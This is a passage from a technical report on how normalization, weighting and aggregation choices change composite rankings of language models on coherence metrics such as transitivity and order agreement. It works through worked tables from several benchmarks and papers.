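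Raw percentages are the easiest to read, and with them a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are included. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, advises against normalizing indicators that already share a standard, such as the percentages of firms that use various computing tools. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4. Normalisation*, warns that a shared unit may not be enough to make indicators comparable. National income per head and research spending per head are both in euros, but a difference of 100 euros means something different in each.

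Coherence metrics have the same problem. Strict monotonicity and isotonic R² both run from 0 to 1, but it isn't obvious how many points on one are worth a point on the other.

### How a scale changes the weights

Min–max scaling is in common use. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data science competitions, uses it within each competition so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. When an evaluator takes a weighted average of min–max scores, the composite for a model with raw scores x₁, x₂ and so on is

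w₁(x₁ − min₁)/range₁ + w₂(x₂ − min₂)/range₂ + …

where w is the weight of a metric and the range is its highest score minus its lowest. Multiplying out gives

(w₁/range₁)x₁ + (w₂/range₂)x₂ + … − a constant.

Subtracting each metric's minimum shifts every model's combined score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Min–max scaling therefore gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the raw scores with each weight divided by its metric's range. The same holds for z-scores, with the standard deviation in place of the range. *ScoringBench* (2026), which compares models that make predictions from tabular data, standardizes scores this way within each dataset.

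The three scores from the ladder experiment show how large the effect can be. Ajayi and colleagues did not combine them, so the composites below are new calculations from their published figures. The scores are weighted equally, and R² is multiplied by 100 for the raw average. The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a recommended index, because it is doubtful that the trend test belongs in a total. Each cell gives the composite, with the model's rank in brackets.

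| Configuration | Raw average | Min–max average | Z-score average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super, reasoning off | 86.0 (1) | 0.961 (1) | 1.03 (1) |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 84.8 (2) | 0.863 (2) | 0.68 (2) |
| Nemotron-3 Super, reasoning on | 81.4 (3) | 0.789 (4) | 0.41 (4) |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning on | 80.7 (4) | 0.780 (5) | 0.38 (5) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 80.2 (5) | 0.757 (6) | 0.29 (6) |
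| Mistral Small 2603, reasoning on | 79.6 (6) | 0.797 (3) | 0.44 (3) |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 77.9 (7) | 0.637 (11) | −0.14 (10) |
| Ministral 3B, reasoning off | 77.8 (8) | 0.687 (8) | 0.06 (8) |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 77.5 (9) | 0.601 (13) | −0.26 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reasoning off | 76.9 (10) | 0.605 (12) | −0.23 (12) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 76.5 (11) | 0.701 (7) | 0.10 (7) |
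| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning on | 75.9 (12) | 0.651 (9) | −0.08 (9) |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 72.1 (13) | 0.500 (14) | −0.62 (14) |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.8 (14) | 0.431 (15) | −0.86 (15) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 65.6 (15) | 0.369 (16) | −1.07 (16) |
| GLM-4.5 Base, reasoning off | 64.6 (16) | 0.640 (10) | −0.15 (11) |

Min–max scaling moves Opus with reasoning from 7th on the raw average to 11th, and the base model from 16th to 10th, because the metrics have very different ranges. Across the 16 configurations, strict monotonicity spans 70.0 points, the trend test 31.6 and R² only 11.2. Scaling divides each metric by its range, so an equal-weight average of the scaled scores gives strict monotonicity about 11% of the weight on the raw scores, the trend test 23% and R² 66%. Opus leads the base model by 70.0 points on strict monotonicity and trails it by 29.4 on the trend test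 and 0.9 on R², which puts it well ahead on the raw average. After scaling, its lead is worth 1.00 and its two deficits are worth 0.93 and 0.08, so the base model finishes slightly ahead.

Z-scores give almost the same weights (11%, 24% and 65%) and almost the same order. Opus again ranks just ahead of the base model, but the two are so close on both scales that rounding in the published figures could swap them.

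An evaluator who asks for "equal weights" could mean either calculation. The raw average makes one point count the same on every metric, while min–max scaling makes the distance from the worst model to the best count the same. Neither method treats the metrics neutrally. In the raw average, strict monotonicity has the most influence on the order because the models differ most on it. Min–max scaling removes that extra influence but, as the OECD handbook warns, can widen the differences on an indicator whose values lie close together. The lowest R² here is 0.853, well above what coin flips would produce, but min–max scaling gives it the same 0 as the lowest strict monotonicity, 10.1%.

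With only two models, min–max scaling gives the better model on each metric a 1 and the other a 0, however small the gap. If every model has the same score on a metric, the scaling is undefined because the range is zero.

### When a third model changes the order of two others

Min–max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores in the comparison set, so the implicit weights can change when models are added or removed. With the base model included, GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning leads Opus with reasoning 0.651 to 0.637 on the min–max average. Without the base model, Opus leads 0.637 to 0.622.

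The base model has the lowest strict monotonicity. Without it, the lowest score is 25.3%, from Nano without reasoning, and the range shrinks from 70.0 points to 54.8. The ranges of the other two metrics stay the same, so each point of strict monotonicity counts for 28% more than before. Opus leads Nano with reasoning by 21.9 points on strict monotonicity and 2.7 on R². Together, these leads now outweigh its 18.8-point deficit on the trend test, and Opus moves ahead. Removing the base model also reverses the pair on the z-score average. On the raw average, Opus leads by 77.9 to 75.9 with or without the base model.

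One could reasonably include the base model as a useful baseline, or leave it out because the researchers measured it differently from the rest. Someone who wanted Nano to win could also deliberately add a weak model. Any added model with a strict monotonicity below about 18% would put Nano ahead, provided its other two scores fell within the existing ranges.

Z-scores use every model's score to set the scale, so they depend less than min–max scaling on the highest- and lowest-scoring models. A single extreme model can still change the standard deviation a lot. For strict monotonicity, removing the base model lowers the standard deviation from 19.0 to 14.6.

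Extreme values do not distort ranks, because a model in last place stays there however badly it does. Ranks also need no common unit, but they discard the distances between scores. On strict monotonicity, the configurations ranked 8 to 12 are within 1.8 points of one another (58.2% to 60.0%), while the last two are 15.2 points apart but differ by only one rank. Domínguez-Torreiro cautions that equal gaps in rank need not represent equal differences in performance, and that averages of ranks then lose their usual meaning.

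Average ranks can also depend on which items are compared. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and output length in 57 exam subjects and averaged the three ranks. In 44 of the subjects, they found cases where adding one model reversed the order of two others.

### Fixed anchors

An evaluator can avoid this dependence by choosing the two ends of the scale in advance. Each model's score then depends only on its own results, so adding or removing models cannot change how two others rank against each other.

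The usual lower anchor is the score of a random chooser. *Scores Normalization*, Hugging Face's documentation for a public leaderboard of language models, gives the example of a test with four possible answers per question. Guessing gets 25% right, so a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 47%. Raw percentages are seriously misleading for coherence metrics because the chance of passing a check at random depends on how many items it covers. A model that passes 80% of transitivity checks is barely better than random if each check covers three items (a rescaled score of 20%), but much better if each covers five (77%).

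Fixed anchors also imply weights, since the evaluator divides by the distance between them, but these weights don't change when a new model is added. For the ladder data, the lower anchors could be a coin-flipper's scores: 0.2% on strict monotonicity, 5% on the trend test and roughly 0.5 on R². With perfect scores as upper anchors, R² gets about half of the weight on the raw scores and the other two metrics get about a quarter each. Opus with reasoning then ranks 7th and the base model 15th, close to their positions on the raw average. Both positions stay the same for any lower R² anchor between 0.45 and 0.55.

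The scores still depend heavily on which random chooser sets the lower anchor. With the coin-flipper, Opus with reasoning leads Nano with reasoning by 0.756 to 0.731. If the evaluator instead uses the chooser that picks an arbitrary answer to each question and repeats it, and leaves the R² anchor at 0.5, both models score about 0.69. That chooser is arguably the better match for models tested at temperature zero.

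Models can also score below the lower anchor. A model that always picks the first option listed has an order agreement of 0%, while one that picks at random would have about 50%. Hugging Face sets such scores to zero, so every model below chance gets the same score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps values outside the range. Its anchors are the scores of two reference models, a weaker one that the developers aim to match or beat and a stronger one that is the current target. This suits a team tracking its own progress, but according to the report, composites are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

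The upper anchor is often harder to choose. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) makes this point about ordinary tests of ability, where the best achievable score may be unknown. Most coherence metrics have an obvious upper limit, perfect consistency, but exploitability measured in dollars does not, and the choice of limit can then decide the ranking. The evaluma software tutorial *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark* gives an example with three invented models, two metrics that run from 0 to 1, and an error measure with no upper limit.

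| Invented model | First metric | Second metric | Error | Average if an error of 100 scores 0 | Average if an error of 1,000 scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Model 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 45 | 0.657 | 0.792 |
| Model 3 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 28 | 0.707 | 0.791 |

The tutorial uses a limit of 100, which puts Model 1 first and Model 2 last. The last column is an added calculation. A limit of 1,000 compresses the errors into such a small part of the scale that they hardly affect the combined score, and the ranking reverses completely.

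*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which scores the quality of tests for language models, divides scores on metrics with no upper limit by 1.25 times the highest observed value. Changing the factor of 1.25 barely affected its ranking. However, a new highest value would rescale every other score on that metric.

*TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for fixed anchors in general. When a new option falls outside the anchors, the evaluator has to discard it or move the anchors, and moving them makes reversals possible again. Theoretical limits can also be too wide to be useful. In the paper's example, grades could run from 0 to 100 but in practice lie between 15 and 40, where 35 is a high mark.

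### Differences near the ceiling

Coherence scores are more likely to bunch at the top. In the ladder experiment, models directly comparing two steps of the same ladder favoured the higher step between 90.8% and 99.4% of the time. If the scores are rescaled so that random choice (50%) is 0 and perfection (100%) is 1, they run from 0.82 to 0.99. Because this range is narrow, the metric would have little influence on a composite, even though the lowest model, Ministral 3B, makes about 15 times as many errors as the highest, GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

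A logarithmic scale measures ratios between violation rates instead of differences between percentages. Raising consistency from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but cuts violations tenfold, from 10 in a thousand to 1. On the scale −log₁₀(1 − x), where x is the consistency rate as a fraction, the score rises from 2 to 3. Going from 90% to 99% also adds 1, as does going from 0% to 90%.

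Two invented models show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Invented model | Transitivity | Order agreement | Raw average | Average on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99.9% | 60% | 79.95% | 1.70 |
| Q | 99% | 80% | 89.5% | 1.35 |

On the raw average, Q wins because its lead of 20 points on order agreement outweighs P's lead of 0.9 points on transitivity. On the log scale, P wins because its tenfold lower rate of transitivity violations outweighs Q's twofold lower rate of order violations. Averaging the logarithms ranks P and Q by the geometric mean of their violation rates, which is 2.0% for P and 4.5% for Q.

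Switching from a raw average to a log scale also reverses a ranking in real data. Opus with reasoning has a strict monotonicity of 80.1% and prefers the higher step in 98.2% of direct comparisons, compared with 58.6% and 99.4% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Opus has the better raw average, 89.2% to 79.0%, but GPT-5.4 leads on the log scale, 1.30 to 1.22. GPT-5.4 has about twice as many curves with a drop but a third as many errors in direct comparisons.

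Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each violation matters. If an agent makes 10,000 trades and loses money on each inconsistent one, 99% consistency means 100 losses and 99.9% means 10, so the ratio matters. If the score is meant to describe how a model usually behaves, both models are consistent almost all the time, and the 20-point gap elsewhere seems more important.

The log scale also magnifies flaws in the test. When Ajayi and colleagues checked the ladders with GPT-5.5, a ladder could pass with two disagreements in 42 direct comparisons, an error rate of 4.8%. The difference between error rates of 0.6% and 1.8% could therefore come partly from a few questionable steps. Chance also matters more, because in a test with 1,000 questions, a second violation lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.7, as much as a fall from 50% consistency to 0%.

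A model with no violations has an infinite score, so it would win any composite regardless of its other results. GPT-4o's perfect 1.000 on transitivity would have this effect. A common remedy is to add half a violation and one question to the counts. A perfect record on 100 questions then scores 2.3, and a perfect record on 10,000 scores 4.3. The longer test provides stronger evidence of consistency, but scores on this scale are comparable only between models that answered the same number of questions.

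## Setting the weights

Once the metrics share a scale, the evaluator has to decide how much each one counts. In a weighted average, a model A with scores a₁, a₂ and so on gets a total of w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Subtracting model B's total from A's shows that A leads when

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of models A and B exactly when each scores higher than the other on at least one metric. Putting nearly all the weight on a metric where A is better makes A lead, and putting it on one where B is better makes B lead. If A dominates B, it scores at least as high on every metric, so B can't get ahead.

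If model A is ahead of model B by p on one of two metrics and behind by q on the other, A has the higher combined score when the first metric has more than q/(p + q) of the weight. For GPT-4o and Haiku, this gives the 58% threshold found earlier (0.197/0.340).

### Three models and three metrics

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues is early and used old models, but it measured transitivity, order agreement and negation agreement on the same systems. In one task, ten models judged which of two summaries was more coherent. The table shows three of these models, with transitivity measured on sets of five summaries. The last two columns, with ranks in brackets, were calculated for this report.

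| Model | Transitivity | Order agreement | Negation agreement | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 86.6 | 59.3 | 84.0 | 76.6 (1) | 83.6 (3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 72.0 (2) | 85.3 (2) |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 68.7 (3) | 87.2 (1) |

The two sets of weights give opposite orders. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) points out that the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between the two metrics. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, one point of transitivity makes up for a loss of eight points of order agreement.

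Llama-2-13B trails Llama-3-8B by 4.4 points on transitivity and 16.8 on order agreement, and leads by 35.1 on negation. It is therefore ahead when

35.1 × (negation weight) > 4.4 × (transitivity weight) + 16.8 × (order weight).

If the other two weights are equal, this simplifies to a negation weight above 10.6/45.7, or about 0.23.

Because the three weights add up to 1, every choice of weights is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one metric has all the weight, and the points where two models tie form a straight line. The diagram shows the triangle in steps of 10%. A "2" means that Llama-2-13B leads Llama-3-8B, and a "3" means that Llama-3-8B leads.

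```
                    2                  negation 100%
                   2 2
                  2 2 2
                 2 2 2 2
                2 2 2 2 2
               2 2 2 2 2 2
              2 2 2 2 2 2 2
             2 2 2 2 2 2 2 3
            2 2 2 3 3 3 3 3 3
           3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3
          3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3
 transitivity 100%         order 100%
```

The line where the two Llama models tie runs from the left edge, where negation has 11% of the weight, to the right edge, where it has 32%. Mistral adds two more lines, one for each pair it belongs to. All three models tie at the point where the lines meet, with about 64% of the weight on transitivity, 19% on order agreement and 17% on negation. The lines divide the triangle into six regions, one for each possible ranking of the models. Llama-2-13B comes first in 58% of the area, Llama-3-8B in 34% and Mistral in 7%.

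Weights matter less across the full list of ten models. One model dominates the other in 17 of the 45 pairs, and weights can reverse the order of the remaining 28. The paper gives two order scores for Phi-3-mini, 66.9 and 46.9, and with the lower one the number of dominated pairs falls to 15. Only DeepSeek-chat-v2, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-medium can take first place, because each of the other seven is dominated by at least one of these three. Whether weights can reverse a pair also depends on the task. When the models judged the relevance of documents or the order of events, Mistral dominated Llama-2-13B, so no weights could have put Llama-2-13B ahead.

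*DSAEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science problems, applied the same grid of 66 weightings to its scores for reasoning, code and final result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first among 13 agents under 60 of the weightings, and MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first under the other six, which put the most weight on code.

### Why a weight differs from influence

People tend to read a metric's weight as its importance to the result. Paruolo and colleagues measure a metric's actual influence by how much less the composite would vary, on average, if that metric were held fixed. When the relationship between the metric and the composite is linear, this is their squared correlation.

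They illustrate the gap with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the dean has standardized all three, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other but not at all with publications. Publications then have an influence of 0.23, compared with 0.66 for each of the other two, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications hardly count.

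Both spread and correlation matter in the summary-judging data. Across the ten models, the standard deviation is 4.4 points for transitivity, 8.5 for order agreement and 12.6 for negation. Transitivity and order agreement have a correlation of 0.43, and negation is almost uncorrelated with either (0.02 and 0.03). The table gives each metric's influence, calculated from the published scores.

| Weights for transitivity, order and negation | Transitivity | Order agreement | Negation agreement |
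|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, on raw scores | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Equal, on z-scores | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 50%, 25% and 25%, on raw scores | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With equal weights on the raw scores, negation has the most influence because the models differ most on it. Converting to z-scores makes the spreads equal, but negation then has the least influence because the other two metrics tend to rise and fall together. The conversion also puts Llama-3-8B ahead of Llama-2-13B. To give the three metrics nearly equal influence, the evaluator would have to give transitivity twice the weight of each of the others.

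Sometimes no sensible weights give each metric its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues looked for such weights in five well-known indices, and in four of them at least one weight had to be negative. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and national income 33%, yet their influence was nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.84. All the indicators in that index ranked countries in much the same way, so the weights made little difference. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) separates the influence a metric has on its own from the influence due to its correlation with other metrics. If nearly all of a metric's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight will hardly change the result.

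Equally weighted scores can also have unequal influence under other combining rules. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark of small models that handle images and text, combines seven scores with a harmonic mean, which responds most to the lowest score. Each score nominally counts for 14%, but two averaged 29% and 26% of the effective weight across 42 models.

However, low influence can be acceptable. Eleven of the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table, all except Haiku, score at least 0.957 on transitivity, so even with half the weight, the metric can separate two of them by only about 0.02 in the combined score. Someone who considers transitivity essential could accept that, since all eleven nearly satisfy it. Raising the metric's influence to match its weight would rank the models largely on tiny differences. Influence also depends on which models are being compared, whereas the order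 of two particular models depends only on the weights and their own scores.

### Counting the same thing twice

The OECD handbook notes that if two metrics measure the same thing, that thing receives the sum of their weights. Suppose an evaluator adds three transitivity tests to the example above, all with the same results as the original test, and weights the six metrics equally. Transitivity then has two thirds of the weight, and Mistral moves from last to first among the three models, even though the added tests provide no new information about them.

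Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found this problem in a public leaderboard that averaged six tests of language models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, and they estimated that the six scores contained about as much independent information as 1.7 separate ones. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leader to fourth place. When they kept all six tests and drew the weights at random, a different model came first in 38% of trials. They concluded that the choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

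Coherence metrics can overlap because of how researchers define them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a model's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Both position bias and randomness raise this number, so a composite that also includes self-agreement would count the randomness twice. Metrics can also share a cause, such as the position bias that Wang and colleagues linked to cycles.

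To tell duplicates from metrics that are merely correlated, the OECD handbook recommends looking at what the indicators mean as well as at the statistics. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may represent different aspects of adopting technology. For coherence metrics, it helps to check whether a model could fail one and pass the other. A model mostly could not do this with four transitivity tests on different subset sizes, but it easily could with transitivity and order agreement.

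Negatively correlated metrics cause a different problem. Sha and Zhao prove that if two metrics have a correlation of r, no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. In the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, strict monotonicity and the trend test have a correlation of about −0.54, so no such composite of the two can have a correlation above about 0.48 with both. Becker and colleagues regard negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem, and mention an index whose reviewers concluded that its indicators should be shown side by side rather than combined.

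### Equal weights and expert judgement

Equal weights are the most common choice in composite indicators. They are easy to explain and suit cases where people don't know or cannot agree which metric matters more. Choosing them is still a judgement, and their effect depends on how many metrics the evaluator has for each requirement. One remedy is to average the metrics within each requirement and then weight the requirements equally. In the example with six metrics, this would have kept transitivity's weight at one third.

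Expert judgement at least makes the priorities explicit. In the budget method, each expert distributes 100 points among the metrics and the evaluator averages the results. In *Weighting methods*, a set of European Commission training slides, Kovacic recommends using no more than ten metrics and warns that experts may disagree. When 42 experts weighted the parts of a poverty index, those from China had very different views from the rest on ten of the components, so the average weights may not reflect any expert's opinion.

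In another method, experts compare the metrics in pairs, and their answers can be incoherent in the same way as a model's. In Kovacic's example, an expert considers the second indicator three times as important as the first, and the first five times as important as the third. The second should then be 15 times as important as the third, but the expert answers seven, and the scale doesn't allow any answer above nine. The method includes a consistency check, which small contradictions like this one can pass.

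AI researchers often set the weights themselves. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 on these weights, but trails by 0.608 to 0.619 if reliability gets 40% and business results 50%. The published scores imply that the two swap places when reliability's weight reaches about 31%. The same four models rank highest either way. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models change the register of their answers when prompted to, also has the same top four under every composite tested, but it calls the order of the top three an artefact of the weights.

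### Weights from estimated harm

If the evaluator knows what the model will be used for, the weights can reflect what each kind of failure would cost. Suppose the use gives a model n₁ opportunities for the first kind of failure, each failure costs c₁, and the model avoids it a fraction x₁ of the time. With several kinds of failure, the expected loss is

n₁c₁(1 − x₁) + n₂c₂(1 − x₂) + …

Ranking models from lowest to highest loss gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted average of their raw scores, with each weight proportional to n × c. The costs set the scale, so there is no need to choose one separately. This method assumes that losses are additive and that models fail as often in use as in the test.

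Liu and colleagues studied one such use, in which models sort summaries by comparing two at a time. They measured the rank correlation between the sorted list and human judgements. Sorting never involves a negated question, so negation agreement should get no weight. Without it, both Llama-3-8B and Mistral dominate Llama-2-13B, the winner under equal weights. Between those two, Llama-3-8B leads if order agreement has more than about 20% of the weight. In the sorting test, Llama-3-8B had a correlation of 0.377 and Mistral had 0.277.

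The weights also depend on how the user sets up the task. When the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, Mistral gained 0.035 and Llama-3-8B, which has much higher order agreement, gained 0.012. A user who always averages both orders can give order agreement less weight, but has to ask twice as many questions.

With only five models, the experiment is too small to determine the weights. The models' results tracked their agreement with human judgements on single pairs more closely than they tracked either coherence metric. Mistral, for example, had the second-highest transitivity of the five but the worst result.

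Estimating harm also helps identify metrics that deserve little weight on their own. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models acting as judges can be highly repeatable while being severely biased towards answers in one position. If a use compares each pair of answers only once, a large weight on stability would give a high score to a judge that reliably picks whichever answer comes first.

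Public health researchers have gone further in basing weights on effects. *Benchmarking alcohol policy based on stringency and impact* scored each area of policy from 1 to 5 according to evidence of its effectiveness. The researchers then tried 19,683 combinations of weights, moving them up or down by one, and kept the set whose scores correlated best with recorded alcohol consumption. An evaluator of AI models could do the same with an outcome such as money lost to bad trades. But a composite whose weights were chosen to fit an outcome will correlate with it, so only new data could show whether the composite predicts anything.

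### Weights derived from the data

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of metrics that varies most across the models. The evaluator does not have to choose the weights, but the method gives more weight to metrics that are correlated with each other, whether or not they matter. Kovacic shows this with the European Skills Index, where the method gave three parts of the index weights of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.23. The part least correlated with the others received the lowest weight. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights are hard to interpret and do not reflect the priorities the index is supposed to represent.

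On the summary-judging scores, this supposedly objective method gives almost opposite results depending on whether the analyst standardizes the metrics first. With standardization, transitivity and order agreement each get about 48% of the weight and negation gets 5%. Llama-3-8B then leads, followed by Mistral and Llama-2-13B. Without standardization, negation gets about 96% because its scores vary the most, and Llama-2-13B leads again.

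The choice of weights can have a large or small effect on a ranking. Kovacic reports that switching from equal weights to principal component weights moved countries by an average of 0.51 places in the Social Progress Index. In *University–industry R&D linkage metrics*, Eindhoven University of Technology ranked first with principal component weights and 29th with equal weights.

Latent-trait models take a different approach. They assume that one hidden quantity explains all of a model's scores and estimate it from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for capability, with the formula

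score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each AI model has its own capability, and each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty. The researchers fitted all of these together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A benchmark reveals most about models near its own difficulty, where the curve is steepest, and little about models that score close to 0% or 100%. The method can also compare models that took different tests, which a plain average cannot do fairly.

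The method assumes that a single quantity underlies the scores, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Their formula predicted scores that were too low for some Claude models on a coding benchmark and too high on one with images. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains an index based on this method, warns that highly specialised models may get low scores and that a model's index score can change when data on other models are added.

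For coherence, the assumption that a single hidden trait underlies all the metrics needs testing. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated a hidden reliability for each of several judge models, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely the models' choices formed cycles. The estimates therefore summarize transitivity well, but they may contain little information about the other requirements. Among the ten models that judged summaries, negation agreement was almost unrelated to either transitivity or order agreement, so a single hidden trait could not account for all three.

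## Choosing the rule that combines the metrics

A weighted average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. That suits only some uses of a coherence score, so the evaluator also has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several metrics into one score or ranking.

| Rule | What it uses | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Scores | A high total | Whether one score is far below the others |
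| Geometric or harmonic mean | Scores | High scores with no weak one | Part of the value of very high scores |
| Minimum | Scores | A high lowest score | Every score except the lowest |
| Pass/fail thresholds | Scores | Reaching each required level | The distance from each required level |
| Mean rank | Order on each metric | Placing high on many metrics | The size of every gap |
| Pairwise majority | Order on each metric | Beating each rival on more metrics than not | The size of every gap |
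| Kemeny ranking | Order on each metric | Contradicting the metrics as little as possible | The size of every gap |

The examples below use three scores from the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues: accuracy in direct comparisons, strict monotonicity and the trend test. They cover the 15 configurations that have all three scores. The composites and rankings are again new calculations, meant only to illustrate the rules, and they use equal weights unless stated otherwise.

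### One family of means

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all cases of one formula, the power mean. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

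The exponent p determines how much a point on a weak metric counts compared with a point on a strong one. A small gain on a metric with score s raises the mean in proportion to s^(p − 1). If a model scores 80 on one metric and 40 on another, a point on the weaker metric counts the same as a point on the stronger one in the arithmetic mean, twice as much in the geometric mean and four times as much in the harmonic mean.

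In *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides, Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) compare the arithmetic and geometric means for a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by 4.5%. The geometric mean rises by 4.1% with an extra point for water and by 20.4% with one for sanitation. Similarly, if a developer used a geometric mean of coherence metrics as a training reward, improving the model's weakest metric would raise the reward most.

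Four configurations from the ladder experiment show how the exponent can change a ranking.

| Configuration | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super, reasoning off | 86.4 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 71.9 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 85.7 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 78.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning on | 77.8 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 58.2 |

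GPT-5.4 Mini scores higher than Nano on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric mean, because its strict monotonicity is lower (54.1 versus 58.2). Nemotron scores higher than GLM on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means but lower on the minimum. The two models swap places at a power-mean exponent of about −1.4, so an evaluator who tried only those three means would miss the reversal.

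Most models keep roughly the same place when the rule changes. Across the 15 configurations, the arithmetic ranking has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the harmonic ranking and 0.87 with the ranking by minimum. Rankings on tests of ability are similarly stable. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests 26 models on long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM*, the rank correlations between the harmonic ranking and the alternatives were at least 0.94, although individual models could move by up to ten places. The order of two particular models can therefore depend on the exponent even when the overall ranking is stable.

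### Which mean suits coherence

The right rule depends on how failures combine when the model is used. If each failure causes a separate loss, the losses add up, so the arithmetic mean fits. If a task requires the model to pass one independent check of each kind, its chance of success is the product of its pass rates, and the geometric mean ranks models in the same order as that product. If a trader can look for a model's weakest point and exploit it repeatedly, the lowest score matters most.

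An evaluator can also use different types of mean at different stages. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines the three parts of its Human Development Index with a geometric mean, but it calculates one of them, education, as an arithmetic mean of two measures of schooling. UNDP's *Technical Notes* state that this allows one measure to compensate fully for the other, which UNDP considers acceptable here. The equivalent for coherence would be to take an arithmetic mean of several transitivity tests, then a geometric mean of the resulting transitivity score, order agreement and the other requirements.

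The geometric mean has a practical advantage over the arithmetic mean, because changing a metric's unit doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling every model's score on one metric multiplies all the composites by the same factor. But moving a metric's zero point can change the ranking. After min–max scaling, any model that comes last on one metric gets a composite of 0. The geometric mean can't be used with z-scores, because about half of them are negative.

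Real zeros cause the same problem. A geometric mean that included Buchanan and Foster's identical-options test would give a score of 0 to Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, however well they did on the other metrics, even though failing that test has no economic cost.

The ranking can also depend on whether the evaluator takes the geometric mean of the violation rates or of the scores, because the first rewards a model for one nearly perfect metric and the second penalises it for one weak metric. In the earlier example, the geometric mean of the violation rates ranked model P above model Q because P has almost no transitivity violations. The geometric mean of the scores ranks Q higher, 89.0% to 77.4%, because P's order agreement is only 60%.

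### Averaging over exponents

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one exponent. In that paper, "coherence" means balance across abilities such as memory, reasoning and vision, not whether a model's choices are consistent, so a model could score equally well on every ability test and still have cyclic preferences.

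Fourati applied the method to ten ability scores for two OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 58% on the arithmetic mean and 24% on the average over exponents, while GPT-4 scored 27% and 7%. GPT-5's score drops largely because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole composite zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise it to about 40%.

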